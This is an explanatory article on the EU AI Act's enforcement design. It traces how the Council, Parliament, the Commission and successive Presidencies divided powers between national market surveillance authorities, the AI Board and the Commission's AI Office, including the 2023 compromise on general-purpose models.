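# The Council's preference for national enforcement of the EU AI Act

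## How EU rules are enforced, and what the Commission proposed for AI in 2021

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on AI. It bans some uses of AI and sets conditions for others that it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. While the EU was writing the law, its institutions disagreed about whether the authorities of the 27 member states should enforce it or the European Commission, the EU's executive, should do so for all of them. Enforcing it means investigating AI companies, ordering them to change or withdraw products, and fining them.

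The member states, which act together through the Council of the European Union, wanted their own authorities to enforce the AI Act, and the law passed in 2024 gave them most of what they wanted. Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, describes a "hybrid enforcement model". National authorities enforce the rules on AI systems, meaning finished applications, while the Commission alone, through its AI Office, enforces those on general-purpose models, which companies build into many different products. Amendments in 2026 moved enforcement for some AI systems to the Commission as well.

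### How the EU makes a law

The Commission drafts and proposes a law. Parliament, which voters elect directly, and the Council, made up of national ministers, each amend the draft. It becomes law once both approve the same text.

Officials below the level of ministers do most of the Council's work. According to the Council of the European Union's *The ordinary legislative procedure*, a working party of national experts goes through the technical points, and Coreper, the committee of the member states' ambassadors to the EU, handles the politically sensitive ones. The Presidency, which passes to a different member state every six months, chairs this work, writes the compromise drafts and negotiates for the Council. Slovenia, France and Czechia held it in turn while the Council worked out its position on the AI Act, and Spain held it during the final negotiations in late 2023.

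A general approach is the position ministers agree on before the Council negotiates with Parliament. Under the Council of the European Union's *Legislative transparency approach* (2019), ministers normally endorse the first negotiating mandate as a general approach, but Coreper endorses the mandate instead if the Presidency judges that going to ministers would delay the process. Ministers agreed their general approach on the AI Act on 6 December 2022.

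The Presidency then meets Parliament's negotiators and the Commission in trilogues, informal meetings where the three work towards a common text. Most of the bargaining happens there, but each institution must still formally approve the outcome. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) links trilogues to the speed of EU lawmaking, noting that 86% of proposals in the 2019–2024 term passed at first reading, without a second round of amendments.

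### Three ways of enforcing EU law

The EU relies on national inspectors for most products. *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) sets the framework for toys, machinery, radio equipment and many other goods. Each member state designates one or more market surveillance authorities, which check products already on the market. These authorities can demand technical documents and access to embedded software, inspect premises unannounced, buy samples under a cover identity, reverse-engineer them, and impose penalties.

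Suppose the Danish authority suspects that a connected toy breaks the rules. It must first give the manufacturer time to respond, normally at least ten working days, and can then order the manufacturer to fix the fault by a set date. If the manufacturer does nothing, the authority bans the toy from the Danish market or has it recalled, and informs the Commission and the other member states. Authorities in those states must then presume that the toy breaks the rules, unless one of them has concluded the opposite from its own investigation.

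Any of the 27 states can start such a case, wherever the product is on sale, and it can use inspectors who already know the sector. Authorities in one state can use evidence from another without further formalities. But the system depends on every state paying for enough competent staff, and the duty to help other states has a major exception. An authority that cannot get the information it needs may ask its counterpart in another state, which has 30 days to supply it. The counterpart can refuse if the request would "substantially impair" its own work, which the authorities with the fewest staff can most easily claim.

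Some governments expected AI to expose this weakness. The Council of the European Union's *Presidency options paper for the policy orientation debate* (2022), which Czechia wrote as it prepared to take over the Presidency, lists their worry that national authorities lacked the capacity and know-how to enforce AI rules online. Regulation 2019/1020 partly addresses this by letting the Commission designate shared facilities that run tests for national authorities, but these facilities do not help a state that has no staff to send them cases.

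Data protection works differently. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, also relies on national authorities, but a company active in several states deals mainly with the one in the country of its main EU base. That body is the lead authority, and lawyers call the arrangement the one-stop shop. Other authorities with a stake in the case can object to the lead authority's draft decision. If they cannot settle the matter among themselves, it goes to the European Data Protection Board, on which all the national authorities sit, and the board's decision binds them. WhatsApp felt the effect: the board used this procedure to have Ireland's fine raised considerably, to €225 million, as Linkomies reports in *What is the future for the EU GDPR One-Stop-Shop?*

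So a company gets one main regulator instead of 27, and no single state can decide a European case entirely on its own. The drawback is a bottleneck. Ireland's authority leads for Google, Facebook, Apple and Microsoft, Linkomies notes, and some commentators blame it for holding up enforcement against all of them. The law firm Matheson, in *New era for cross border GDPR enforcement*, also points to delays in handling complaints and to procedures that differ between states. The EU has since passed a second regulation to set common procedures and deadlines. It was published in the Official Journal on 12 December 2025, according to the European Parliament's *Further specifying procedural rules relating to the enforcement of the General Data Protection Regulation*, but it covers only cases from after 2 April 2027, almost nine years after the GDPR began to apply. In *GDPR not useful for systemic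 issues*, the Law Society of Ireland quotes Professor Kranenborg, who saw benefits in the new rules but agreed with those who would send the bigger cross-border cases straight to the European level.

The Digital Services Act of 2022 does roughly that for online platforms. National authorities supervise most of them. For platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, the Commission can open an investigation, demand documents and impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. It does not have to wait for the country where the platform has its headquarters to act, and its team can build up expertise that 27 national teams would struggle to match.

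But when the Commission enforces the rules, the EU has to find the staff and money, and national governments lose control over the cases. The Commission also ends up regulating individual companies while it proposes laws and conducts trade policy, which makes its independence easier to question. Companies also challenge its decisions in court. Novelli, Hacker and colleagues (2024) note in *A Robust Governance for the AI Act* that Zalando and Amazon have disputed their classification as very large platforms. They expect similar disputes under the AI Act, where providers can contest the Commission's decision to class a general-purpose model as a systemic risk. They see this right as a needed check on the Commission, but also as a way for rich companies to delay the stricter rules.

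### Implementing and delegated acts

Enforcing an EU law takes more detail than the law itself contains, and the Commission writes most of that detail after the law is adopted. It can use two instruments, and member states have much more say over one than the other.

An implementing act sets out how to apply a law uniformly across the EU. Before adopting one, the Commission normally has to submit a draft to a committee of national experts. *Decision-making process*, by the Council of the European Union, describes the examination procedure, the stricter of the two procedures for this. If a qualified majority of states (at least 15 of the 27, with at least 65% of the EU's population) votes for the draft, the Commission adopts it. If a qualified majority votes against, the Commission may not adopt it, but can go to an appeal committee or submit a new version. If there is no qualified majority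 either way, the Commission may usually adopt the draft. Under the other procedure, the advisory one, the committee's opinion does not bind the Commission.

A delegated act supplements the law or amends its non-essential parts. The Commission consults national experts but adopts the act without their vote. The Council and Parliament then have two months to object, and they can extend this period once. Either can stop the act by objecting, but the Council needs a qualified majority to do so.

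A government that dislikes a detail can therefore bargain over an implementing act while it is still a draft, but with a delegated act it has to find enough allies to reject the finished text. EIPA's *Delegated act or implementing act* (2020), a briefing from the European Institute of Public Administration, reports that Council members favour implementing acts wherever possible for this reason. Parliament tends to prefer delegated acts, because it can veto them and has no power over implementing acts. Guidelines that the institutions agreed in 2019 limit the choice for both sides. The Commission can amend a law only by delegated act and can deal with an individual case only by implementing act.

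The Commission's bill for the AI Act listed the techniques that counted as AI in one annex and the high-risk uses in another. It would have let the Commission update the first list and add to the second by delegated act, and so widen the law's reach without a prior vote by the member states. Several governments disliked this, according to the Council of the European Union's 2022 options paper.

### The April 2021 proposal

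The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. In the *Explanatory Memorandum* introducing the bill, it argued that separate national rules would fragment the EU's market, so the rules had to be European. But it proposed that member states enforce the law, "building on already existing structures", and remain free to organise their market surveillance as they saw fit.

The Commission proposed extending Regulation 2019/1020 to AI systems, so that authorities would read every mention of a product in it as including them. Gross (2021) explained in *Proposal for AI Act*, a set of Commission slides presenting the plan to the Council's working party, that this covered stand-alone software and that the duties on businesses would also apply to users of AI systems.

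Each state would name one national supervisory authority to oversee the law, serve as the Commission's single point of contact and represent the state at EU level. By default, the same body would act as market surveillance authority and as notifying authority, which approves the independent bodies that certify some high-risk systems before sale. A state could split these jobs for organisational reasons. Either way, the authorities that already checked machinery or medical devices would check the AI inside them, and financial supervisors would supervise AI at banks. For AI in policing, migration and asylum, a state could choose between its data protection authority and the body that already supervised the agencies concerned.

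These authorities would have had strong powers on paper, including full access to the data that a company had used to train and test its system and, where they needed it to judge compliance, access to the source code. A case would have run as follows:

1. An authority with reason to think that a system endangered health, safety or fundamental rights would evaluate it against the whole law.
2. If the system failed, the authority would order the company to correct, withdraw or recall it by a deadline.
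3. If the company did too little, the authority would restrict the system or remove it from the national market, and notify the Commission and the other states.
4. They would have three months to object. If nobody did, the measure counted as justified and every state had to take matching steps.
5. If a state objected, or the Commission thought the measure contrary to EU law, the Union safeguard procedure began. The Commission would consult the state and the company and decide within nine months of the notification. Its approval obliged all states to take the system off their markets, and its refusal obliged the first state to lift the measure.

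The last step had the Commission decide disputes between states, a job that the GDPR gives to the joint board of national authorities. But the Commission could rule only on action that a national authority had already taken. If the authorities in all 27 states did nothing, the bill gave the Commission no power to investigate an AI company itself, and it could not fine one in any case.

The bill left fines to the member states but capped them. A company could be fined up to €30 million or 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever was higher, for engaging in a banned practice or breaking the rules on the quality of training data. The limit was €20 million or 4% for most other breaches, and €10 million or 2% for giving the authorities false or incomplete information. A court would impose the fine where national law required it.

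Enforcement would have depended heavily on these authorities, because few high-risk systems outside regulated products would have faced an independent check before sale. Providers would assess the systems themselves, with remote biometric identification as the main exception. The European Commission considered this reasonable while expertise in auditing AI was still scarce. In its public consultation, more than half of those who gave a view on enforcement, especially business associations, had asked for self-assessment followed by checks once systems were on the market. Yet the Commission estimated that supervision would take only 1 to 25 full-time staff per member state, depending on what each state already had, or at most 675 people across the EU.

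To coordinate the national authorities, the Commission proposed a European Artificial Intelligence Board. Its members would be the heads of the national supervisory authorities and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions. Its membership was much like that of the data protection board, but it could not decide cases. The bill defined its purpose as advising and assisting the Commission. It would share expertise, encourage uniform practice, and issue opinions and recommendations.

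The Commission would also have chaired the Board, called its meetings, prepared the agenda and provided the secretariat. The members could have adopted their rules of procedure by simple majority, but only with the Commission's consent. A year later, in Council document 8846/22, the Council of the European Union's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil établissant des règles* (2022), the French Presidency struck out both the Commission's chairmanship and the need for its consent.

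## The Council's 2022 design: national authorities and a board run by the states

When the member states' ministers discussed the Commission's bill for the AI Act in October 2021, a number of them stressed effective supervision, according to the Council of the EU (2021). There was also support for a light governance structure and little burden on companies, especially small ones. Over the following year the Council had to decide whether 27 sets of national authorities could achieve both aims, or whether some of the enforcement should go to the Commission.

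In June 2022, two weeks before it took over the Presidency, Czechia used the Council of the EU's *Options paper for the policy orientation debate on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) to put the question to the other governments. Besides the fears about weak national authorities, the paper records that some states wanted the Act to leave room for national law and circumstances. Czechia was wary of centralising, noting that the AI Act differed from recent EU laws with more central enforcement and that moving powers to a central body would need careful thought about practicalities and money.

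### The four options

Czechia offered four options, which governments could combine. Most of them entered the general approach of December 2022.

| Option | What it meant | In the general approach? |
|---|---|---|
| 0: existing draft | National authorities enforce, the AI Board coordinates, the Commission settles disputes | Yes, as the basis |
| 1(i): testing facilities | The Commission designates EU facilities that test AI systems for national authorities | Yes (Article 68a) |
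| 1(ii): expert pool | National authorities can call on a central group of specialists | Yes (Article 68b) |
| 1(iii): emergency mechanism | The Commission fast-tracks expert help and testing for an urgent case | No |
| 2: stronger Board | The Board also advises national authorities and has more tasks | Yes (Articles 56 and 58) |
| 3: direct Commission action | In exceptional circumstances, the Commission investigates and enforces the rules itself | No |

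Under Option 0, the authority in any country where people used a system could open a case. That avoids the GDPR's bottleneck but leaves the company without one main regulator.

Only Option 3 would have let the Commission open a case. Czechia thought it conceivable only for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, and said it would require a budget and procedural safeguards. Under the much milder emergency mechanism, if several states asked (Czechia suggested three), the Commission would have given their case priority for experts and testing facilities, but national authorities would still have made the decisions.

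National experts debated the paper on 5 July. Czechia then put the options with the widest support into its next draft, as it explained that September in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (document 12549/22, 2022). Czechia did not say which states had backed which option.

Italy backed Option 2, a stronger Board, in its notes on the July draft, the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text for Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022). Five smaller states wanted more help from the EU. Belgium, Bulgaria, Latvia, Slovakia and Slovenia's *Non-paper on AI Governance* (2022), an informal discussion document, calls for a permanent support service at the Board or the Commission to help national authorities assess AI systems and interpret the law whenever they needed it. Although the five worried about capacity, they did not ask the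 Commission to take over enforcement, and they wanted the flexibility to merge their own authorities across the EU's various digital laws.

Member states did get the expert pool. Belgium had asked separately, in the Council of the EU's *BE comments on second part of third compromise proposal on AIA* (2022), that the Commission be required to set up the pool if the Board requested it. Nine days later, Czechia's fourth draft, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), document 13102/22, changed "may" to "shall". The Commission would choose the experts and decide how many the pool needed. The experts would advise national authorities on request, support cross-border investigations and help the Commission with disputes between states. But states might have to pay fees for the experts, which could deter the authorities with the least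 money.

### A board of state representatives

France, which held the Council Presidency in the first half of 2022, wanted to give member states more influence through the AI Board. A French draft from February required the Commission to consult the Board before adopting some delegated acts. The Brussels news agency Agence Europe reported in *French Presidency of EU Council wants to strengthen role* that the purpose was to involve member states more in such acts.

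In May, France rewrote the board's membership in the Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022). Each government would send a representative of its choice, whereas the Commission had wanted the head of the national supervisory authority. One of these representatives would chair the board. The Commission would attend without a vote, and the European Data Protection Supervisor would become an observer. France also added eight independent experts selected by the states' representatives, two each for small companies, large companies, academia and civil society.

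Czechia's July draft removed the experts from the Board after about two months. It limited membership to the states' representatives and moved outsiders to a permanent subgroup, as Agence Europe's *Czech Presidency of EU Council wants to review European Commission's powers* reports. Companies, researchers and civil society groups could advise the Board through this subgroup. In September, Czechia added a platform where market surveillance authorities and notifying authorities could cooperate.

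Coreper unanimously approved the final text on 18 November, before ministers adopted it as the general approach. The text is document 14954/22, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022). Under Article 56, each state appoints one representative to the Board for three years, renewable once. The representative must have relevant powers at home but need not work for an enforcement authority, so a ministry official could qualify. The states' representatives adopt the rules of procedure by a two-thirds majority, or 18 of 27. The Commission still convenes meetings and prepares the agenda when the chair asks, and it provides administrative and analytical support. France and Czechia said they wanted more autonomy for the Board, which in practice meant autonomy from the Commission, since governments would pick every voting member.

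Article 58 says that the Board may:

- share expertise and good practice among the states;
- help to align national practice, for example on regulatory sandboxes, where companies try out new systems under an authority's supervision;
- issue opinions and recommendations, on request or on its own initiative, on matters such as technical standards and guidelines for setting fines;
- advise the Commission on changes to the list of high-risk uses and on draft delegated and implementing acts;
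- assist market surveillance authorities and support cross-border investigations, including into systemic risks, if the authorities concerned agree;
- help to assess what training national staff need;
- cooperate with other EU bodies and advise the Commission on international matters.

As in the Commission's bill, the Board can only advise. It cannot overturn a national authority's decision or order the authority to open a case. It has more leverage over the Commission, which must provide guidelines on applying the Act, or the expert pool, if the Board asks for them. Belgium wanted the tasks in Article 58 to be duties, but the final text kept the word "may".

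### Each state chooses its authorities

Article 59 of the general approach drops the single national supervisory authority that the Commission had wanted in every state. Each state needs at least one market surveillance authority and at least one notifying authority. It can give both jobs to one body or divide them among several, and no longer has to explain to the Commission why it chose more than one.

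Article 63 keeps product inspectors and financial supervisors as the default supervisors of AI in their own fields. But in "justified circumstances" a state may now pick another body for either job, provided it ensures coordination. States can still choose who supervises AI in policing, migration and asylum, as the Commission had proposed, and the Council extended that choice to AI in the courts. One country could therefore give most of the work to a digital regulator while another divided it among a dozen inspectorates. Each state's representative on the AI Board is the Board's single point of contact in that country, but companies and citizens get a single point of contact only where the state finds it appropriate.

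The Council also loosened the rules on staffing. The Commission had wanted each authority to keep enough permanent staff with an in-depth understanding of AI, data, fundamental rights and safety risks. It had also wanted each state to report every year on its authorities' resources. In its general approach, the Council instead asked for "adequate" money, suitable equipment and "well qualified" people. States would report one year after the Act entered into force, and then only before later reviews of the law. These changes made it easier for a state to leave its authorities weak, although some governments had worried that national authorities would be too weak.

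### A disputed case

Articles 65 and 66 largely keep the procedure the Commission proposed for dangerous or unlawful AI systems. Suppose job applicants in Portugal complain that hiring software sold across the EU unfairly rejects women. If the Portuguese market surveillance authority has good reason to believe the software poses a risk to fundamental rights, it must assess the software against the whole Act and inform the national body that deals with discrimination. The provider must give the authority access to its documentation and its training and test data. To see the source code, the authority must show that it needs the code to judge compliance and that checks of the data and documentation were not enough. France added the second condition in May 2022.

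The authority finds a breach and sets a deadline by which the provider must correct the software throughout the EU. The provider does nothing, so on 1 March the authority bans the software from the Portuguese market and notifies the Commission and the other states, which have until 1 June to object. If nobody objects, the ban counts as justified and authorities in all the other states must restrict the software too.

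But suppose Finland's authority has examined the same software, found nothing wrong and objects on 20 May. Its objection starts the Union safeguard procedure. The Commission consults the Portuguese authority and the provider, and must decide by 1 December, nine months after Portugal's notification and just over six months after Finland's objection. If the Commission approves the ban, every state, including Finland, has to take matching steps. If the Commission rejects the ban, Portugal must lift it.

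France's May draft created a faster track for practices that the Act prohibits, such as social scoring, which rates people by their behaviour or character. Other states would have 30 days to object and the Commission 60 days to decide, again counting from the notification. In the Portuguese case, objections would be due by 31 March and a decision by 30 April.

Under Article 67, a national authority can act against a high-risk system that complies with the Act but still endangers people. The Commission then reviews the measure, even if no other state objects.

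The Council's design was not purely national. The governments removed the Commission as chair of the AI Board, but they still let the Commission settle disagreements between two states, subject to review by the courts. The Board had no part in those decisions.

As in its own bill, though, the Commission can only review action that a national authority has taken. If Finland clears the hiring software and Portugal never examines it, the Commission has nothing to review. It can stop a state that goes too far, but under these articles it cannot force a lax one to act.

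### The case for and against national enforcement

National enforcement could use existing product inspectors. Under the Council's design, the people who check a machine can also check the AI inside it, whereas a central AI authority would have had to duplicate much of their work or coordinate with all of them. Where a product law already has an equivalent procedure for dangerous products, that procedure replaces Articles 65 to 68. Using existing inspectors is a good argument for national enforcement in the case of machinery, but a weaker one for hiring software, which product inspectors did not already cover.

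A national authority also knows the setting in which people use an AI system. The options paper mentions the wish to leave room for national law but gives no examples. Hiring is an obvious example, since labour law differs from state to state. A rejected job applicant can complain to an authority in their own country, in a language both understand.

The cost argument is weaker. Czechia was right that central enforcement would need money from the EU budget, but 27 national teams cost money too, so national enforcement mainly shifts the cost to national budgets. During a later debate about moving oversight of one group of AI systems to the Commission's AI Office, the Commission estimated that it would need 53 extra staff, while the states would need 117 in total, according to slides that the Council of the EU circulated. The Commission was asking for the work at the time, so it had an interest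 in making this comparison, but it is plausible that one team needs fewer people than 27 teams learning the same things.

Control by the states explains more of the 2022 changes than cost does. The states took over the Board, kept outsiders from sitting on it and gave themselves more choice over who would supervise AI in products and at banks. They also stopped the Commission from updating the list of AI techniques by delegated act, and let it specify those techniques only by implementing act, on which their own experts vote. But the Commission could still add high-risk uses by delegated act, and could now delete them as well.

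The main objection was that some states would enforce the law badly. In spring 2022 France extended the time for setting up national authorities to 12 months because several states had raised concerns about governance, according to document 8508/22, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022). The final law set a later deadline, in August 2025, but *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* (Pinto, 2025) found that a week before that deadline some states still hadn't formally named their authorities. The expert pool and testing facilities would do little about this, because they can help only once an authority exists, notices a problem and asks.

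A provider that operates across borders could face questions from several authorities at once, with no lead authority to bring the cases together. Two authorities could also reach opposite conclusions about the same software. The safeguard procedure can resolve such a conflict, but it may take nine months. The Board can support a joint investigation only if the authorities concerned agree to it.

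Denmark and Belgium wanted a way around this for general-purpose AI. In October 2022, Belgium supported a Danish proposal and suggested letting national authorities hand EU-wide cases to the Commission. The Commission would have had the powers of a market surveillance authority and could have acted in all the states at once. Belgium also suggested putting the Commission's tasks in a single chapter, to make it easier to add enforcement powers later. The five states behind the non-paper argued for settling such questions early because "governance structures tend to last" once set up.

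The general approach included neither of Belgium's suggestions. If a general-purpose system broke the rules across the EU, a national authority would still have had to act against its provider, with whatever help the expert pool could give.

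## General-purpose models and the December 2023 compromise

In their general approach of December 2022, ministers gave national authorities power over general-purpose AI systems but left most of the rules for these systems until later. They defined such a system as one that its provider intends for widely applicable functions, such as recognising speech, answering questions or translating. Under Article 4b, a general-purpose system that people might use for a high-risk purpose, or build into a high-risk system, would have to meet the requirements for high-risk AI. These requirements would not apply until the Commission had adopted an implementing act adapting them, which it would have to do within 18 months of the law's entry into force.

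The Council of the EU said in its cover note that an implementing act would let the member states keep the "final say". This slightly exaggerated their control, since the Commission could usually adopt its draft if the states were split.

Article 4c exempted a provider from the requirements if it excluded all high-risk uses in its instructions, did so in good faith, and had no good reason to expect misuse. Other providers would assess their own systems and keep the technical documentation available to national authorities for ten years.

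If Portuguese employers ranked job applicants with a general-purpose chatbot that broke the adapted requirements, the Portuguese authority could act against the chatbot's provider just as it could against the maker of ordinary hiring software. Article 67 also covered general-purpose systems, so the authority could act if the chatbot met every requirement but still endangered people.

Coreper had approved this text on 18 November 2022, twelve days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Parliament was still working on its own position and paid much more attention to the models behind such products.

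### Parliament's AI Office

Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to its summary, *Artificial Intelligence Act*. It wanted binding requirements for foundation models (then the usual name for general-purpose models) and a European AI Office in place of the AI Board.

The European Parliament's amendments would have made the Office an independent EU body with its own legal personality, budget and staff, based in Brussels. National supervisory authorities would run it through a management board on which each had one vote. The Commission and three other EU bodies would attend without voting. The board would elect its chair from the national members, adopt the budget, and appoint and dismiss the executive director, who could not take instructions from any government.

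The Office would advise the authorities, coordinate joint investigations and mediate in serious disagreements between them. It would also monitor foundation models, hold regular talks with their developers about compliance, set the thresholds for what counted as a large training run, and keep a record of those runs.

But none of the tasks in Parliament's list allowed the Office to fine a company or order it to change a model. Parliament extended the EU's market surveillance regulation to foundation models, which put national authorities in charge of enforcement. In cases involving several states, the authority where the breach took place would lead, and the others would try to reach consensus with it. That arrangement suits a faulty system in one hospital better than a model available everywhere, which may break the rules in 27 states at once.

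Parliament and the Council therefore disagreed less about enforcement than the creation of the new Office might imply. Both relied on national authorities, but Parliament wanted stricter rules for models, a stronger body to coordinate the authorities, and a single supervisory authority in each state, whereas the Council let states name several.

### Resistance to rules on models

The proposal for binding rules on models split the Council. France, Germany and Italy had distanced themselves from the Spanish Presidency's approach by early November 2023. The three governments pressed Spain to change it, and officials from Parliament walked out of a meeting in protest, according to Brussels Signal's *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on AI rules* (2023). Fortune (2023) reported that other member states, like Parliament, wanted rules for foundation models.

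On 18 November, Italy, France and Germany circulated a joint position, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). They welcomed a comprehensive law on AI systems but wanted it to foster innovation and competition. They argued that the risks lie in how people apply AI, so the law should regulate applications, not the technology itself. For foundation models, they wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" and no "un-tested norms", as quoted in Reuters' *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation* (2023).

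Under the proposed self-regulation, developers would have to publish a model card for each foundation model, explaining how it works and what it can and cannot do, according to ITPro's *France, Germany, and Italy align themselves on AI regulation*. They would also publish the results of studies on bias. There would be no sanctions at first, and penalties could follow only if companies repeatedly broke the code.

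The three governments proposed that a European body take charge of AI governance and draw up guidelines, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*. There is strong evidence that they opposed binding rules on models, but their paper is poor evidence that they wanted to keep oversight of models at national level. Still, accepting a European body was a small concession, because a body that enforces a code of conduct without sanctions has little power. A year earlier, Denmark and Belgium had gone further by suggesting that the Commission should be able to take over EU-wide cases about general-purpose AI.

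Three days before the paper appeared, Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, said one possible solution was to leave rules on models out of the law and pass the question to a future AI body and to implementing acts. He said Parliament did not want this. Such a solution would have been close to the Council's 2022 approach.

### The Spanish Presidency looks for a deal

Spain took over talks that had begun on the day of Parliament's vote. At the second trilogue, on 18 July, negotiators settled most of the measures to support innovation. At the third, on 2 and 3 October, they failed to agree on which AI systems would count as high-risk.

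In note 13921/23, which the Council of the EU sent to the ambassadors on 17 October, Spain argued that foundation models were so complex and capable that the EU should centralise its expertise on them. It proposed an AI Office inside the Commission that would request documents, organise compliance checks, investigate after alerts and, as a last resort, suspend a model. Spain wanted the Office to look like a self-standing organisation. Hosting it in the Commission would avoid the cost of a new body and let it share staff and expertise with the teams that enforced other digital laws. Levies on the providers of the most capable models and the most widely used systems could pay for more staff.

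These were ideas for discussion, without draft articles, and Spain asked the ambassadors only for early feedback. At the trilogue on 24 October, negotiators agreed on how to classify high-risk systems but not on foundation models or governance. From 9 to 23 November, Spain consulted the other governments in working party meetings and through written questionnaires. The Council of the EU's note of 24 November records that Spain had addressed "most concerns" in its new drafts, but does not list the concerns or the governments that raised them.

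Spain presented the resulting articles on models on 28 November, in the Council of the EU's note 16097/23. They were much less demanding than the October plan, under which providers of the most capable models would have had to submit them to outside testers vetted by the Office, and then to regular checks by independent auditors. Under the November draft, providers would evaluate their own models, and those whose models posed systemic risks would also assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks.

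Companies could show they met these duties by following a Commission-approved code of practice. This gave France, Germany and Italy part of what they wanted, and Spain itself described the obligations as "very limited". But the obligations would be legally binding. A provider that did not follow the code would have to prove to the Commission that it complied in another way, and the Commission could fine it if it did not.

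The Office's remit also became narrower. The October plan covered general-purpose systems used "at scale", provisionally those with at least 10,000 business users or 45 million end users. By late November, Spain had limited central supervision to models. A national authority would supervise a popular chatbot, while the Commission would supervise the model underneath it. The adopted Act put chatbots under the AI Office too if the same company makes both the model and the system.

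### The division of powers in the November note

Spain told the other governments that the new rules on models required new, more centralised enforcement. The Commission would have exclusive powers to supervise and enforce those rules, and would assign this work to the AI Office. The Office had the same name as the body Parliament had proposed, but it would be part of the Commission, with no legal personality or management board of its own.

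For AI systems, Spain left enforcement with the national authorities and praised the existing "well-functioning market surveillance system". Some of the praise was premature, since no authority had yet enforced the AI Act.

The AI Board kept its 2022 form but gained tasks such as helping to coordinate regulatory sandboxes and advising on enforcement against model providers. Its influence over individual cases, though, would have been small:

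| Power over model providers | What the Commission could do | The Board's part |
|---|---|---|
| Information requests | Demand technical documents and other information needed to check compliance | The AI Office informs it |
| Evaluations | Test a model, itself or through independent experts, if documents are not enough or to investigate systemic risks | The AI Office consults it first |
| Measures | Require a provider to comply or to reduce a systemic risk, if necessary by restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model | The AI Office informs it |
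| Fines | Fine a provider that breaks the rules, withholds information or access, or ignores a required measure | The AI Office informs it |

A scientific panel of independent experts could alert the Office if it suspected that a model posed a concrete risk at EU level. The Board could give an opinion on the alert, and the Commission had to inform the Board before using its powers in response. This duty to inform appears in the article on the panel's alerts, so it is unclear whether it would also cover cases that started in another way. The Board could not block an investigation, demand one or overturn the result.

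Providers had more protection. The Office could hold a "structured dialogue" with a provider before requesting information, access or changes, and could accept the provider's commitments and make them binding. It could order a recall only if an evaluation had raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk. Before fining a provider, the Commission had to share its preliminary findings and hear the provider's response. The EU's Court of Justice could cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

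The focus of expert support had shifted since 2022, when the Council designed its expert pool mainly to help national authorities. In Spain's draft, the scientific panel took over that role, but its first task was to advise the AI Office on models. National authorities could still ask for its help.

National authorities would also have depended on the Commission in cases involving both an AI system and the model it was built on. If the Portuguese authority, for example, suspected that hiring software discriminated because of a flaw in another company's underlying model, it could have asked the Commission to use its powers over that company, but Spain's draft neither obliged the Commission to agree nor set a deadline for its answer. The adopted Act gives authorities more help. An authority that cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the model can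 ask the AI Office, which must supply what it considers relevant within 30 days.

### From the November note to the adopted Act

Spain scheduled the ambassadors' discussion for 1 December to obtain a revised mandate for the final talks. It asked them whether they could accept the rules on models and the new division of powers, and where they would give way on secondary legislation. The note contains Spain's questions but not the ambassadors' answers, so it is not evidence of how widely they supported the plan.

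The fifth trilogue opened in Brussels on 6 December, and negotiators reached a political agreement on the night of 8 to 9 December. The main division of powers in the Act adopted in 2024 follows Spain's note, but several important details differ.

Spain wanted the stricter duties to apply to models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities at least as great as those of the most advanced models. The law would presume that a model had them if its training took more than 10^26 floating-point operations, the basic calculations computers perform. In October, Spain had suggested basing the threshold on the most powerful models expected in 2024 and 2025.

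The adopted Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in Spain's draft. A provider can still argue that its model poses no such risk, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

Spain had also wanted to presume that a model had a significant impact on the EU market, and so posed systemic risk, if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU had access to it. In the adopted Act, that figure is only one of the criteria the Commission considers when deciding whether to designate a model.

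Spain left the maximum fine for model providers blank, as "[X]%" of worldwide turnover. The Act sets it at 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, the same as the national maximum for most breaches involving AI systems. Spain suggested that fines start a year after the Commission adopted the necessary implementing acts, but the Act sets a fixed date of 2 August 2026, one year after model providers' duties began to apply.

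Spain listed six Commission powers to make secondary legislation where Parliament and the Council disagreed on whether to use delegated or implementing acts. It planned to insist on implementing acts, which give member states a vote, but expected to make some concessions.

In the adopted Act, the states kept implementing acts for three of the six powers: the rules for sandboxes, the approval of codes of practice, and the procedure for fining model providers. The Commission updates the compute threshold and the criteria for designating models by delegated act. The Act omits the sixth power, to adapt the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems, and with it the "final say" that the Council had wanted in 2022.

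Governments no longer vote on the threshold, which helps determine which companies face the stricter duties. Governments that dislike a new level can only try to block it afterwards.

Parliament had wanted each member state to have one supervisory authority, which would serve as the single point of contact for the law. Spain kept the Council's position that states could appoint several authorities, but asked governments whether they would name one market surveillance authority as the contact for coordination at EU level. The Act requires them to do so. Companies and foreign authorities therefore know whom to contact, but the contact point has no general power over the other authorities.

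### What each institution gained and gave up

The Council kept most of what it wanted for AI systems. National authorities enforce the rules, each member state decides how many authorities it needs, and the member states' representatives control the Board. In exchange, the member states gave up national enforcement against model providers and their vote on some of the rules that decide which models face stricter duties. France, Germany and Italy won a code of practice as a way to comply, but their opposition to binding rules and early sanctions failed.

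Parliament got duties for model providers written into the law itself and an advisory forum for companies, researchers and civil society, but it did not get an independent AI Office. Under Spain's draft the Board would have appointed the forum's members, but under the adopted Act the Commission does.

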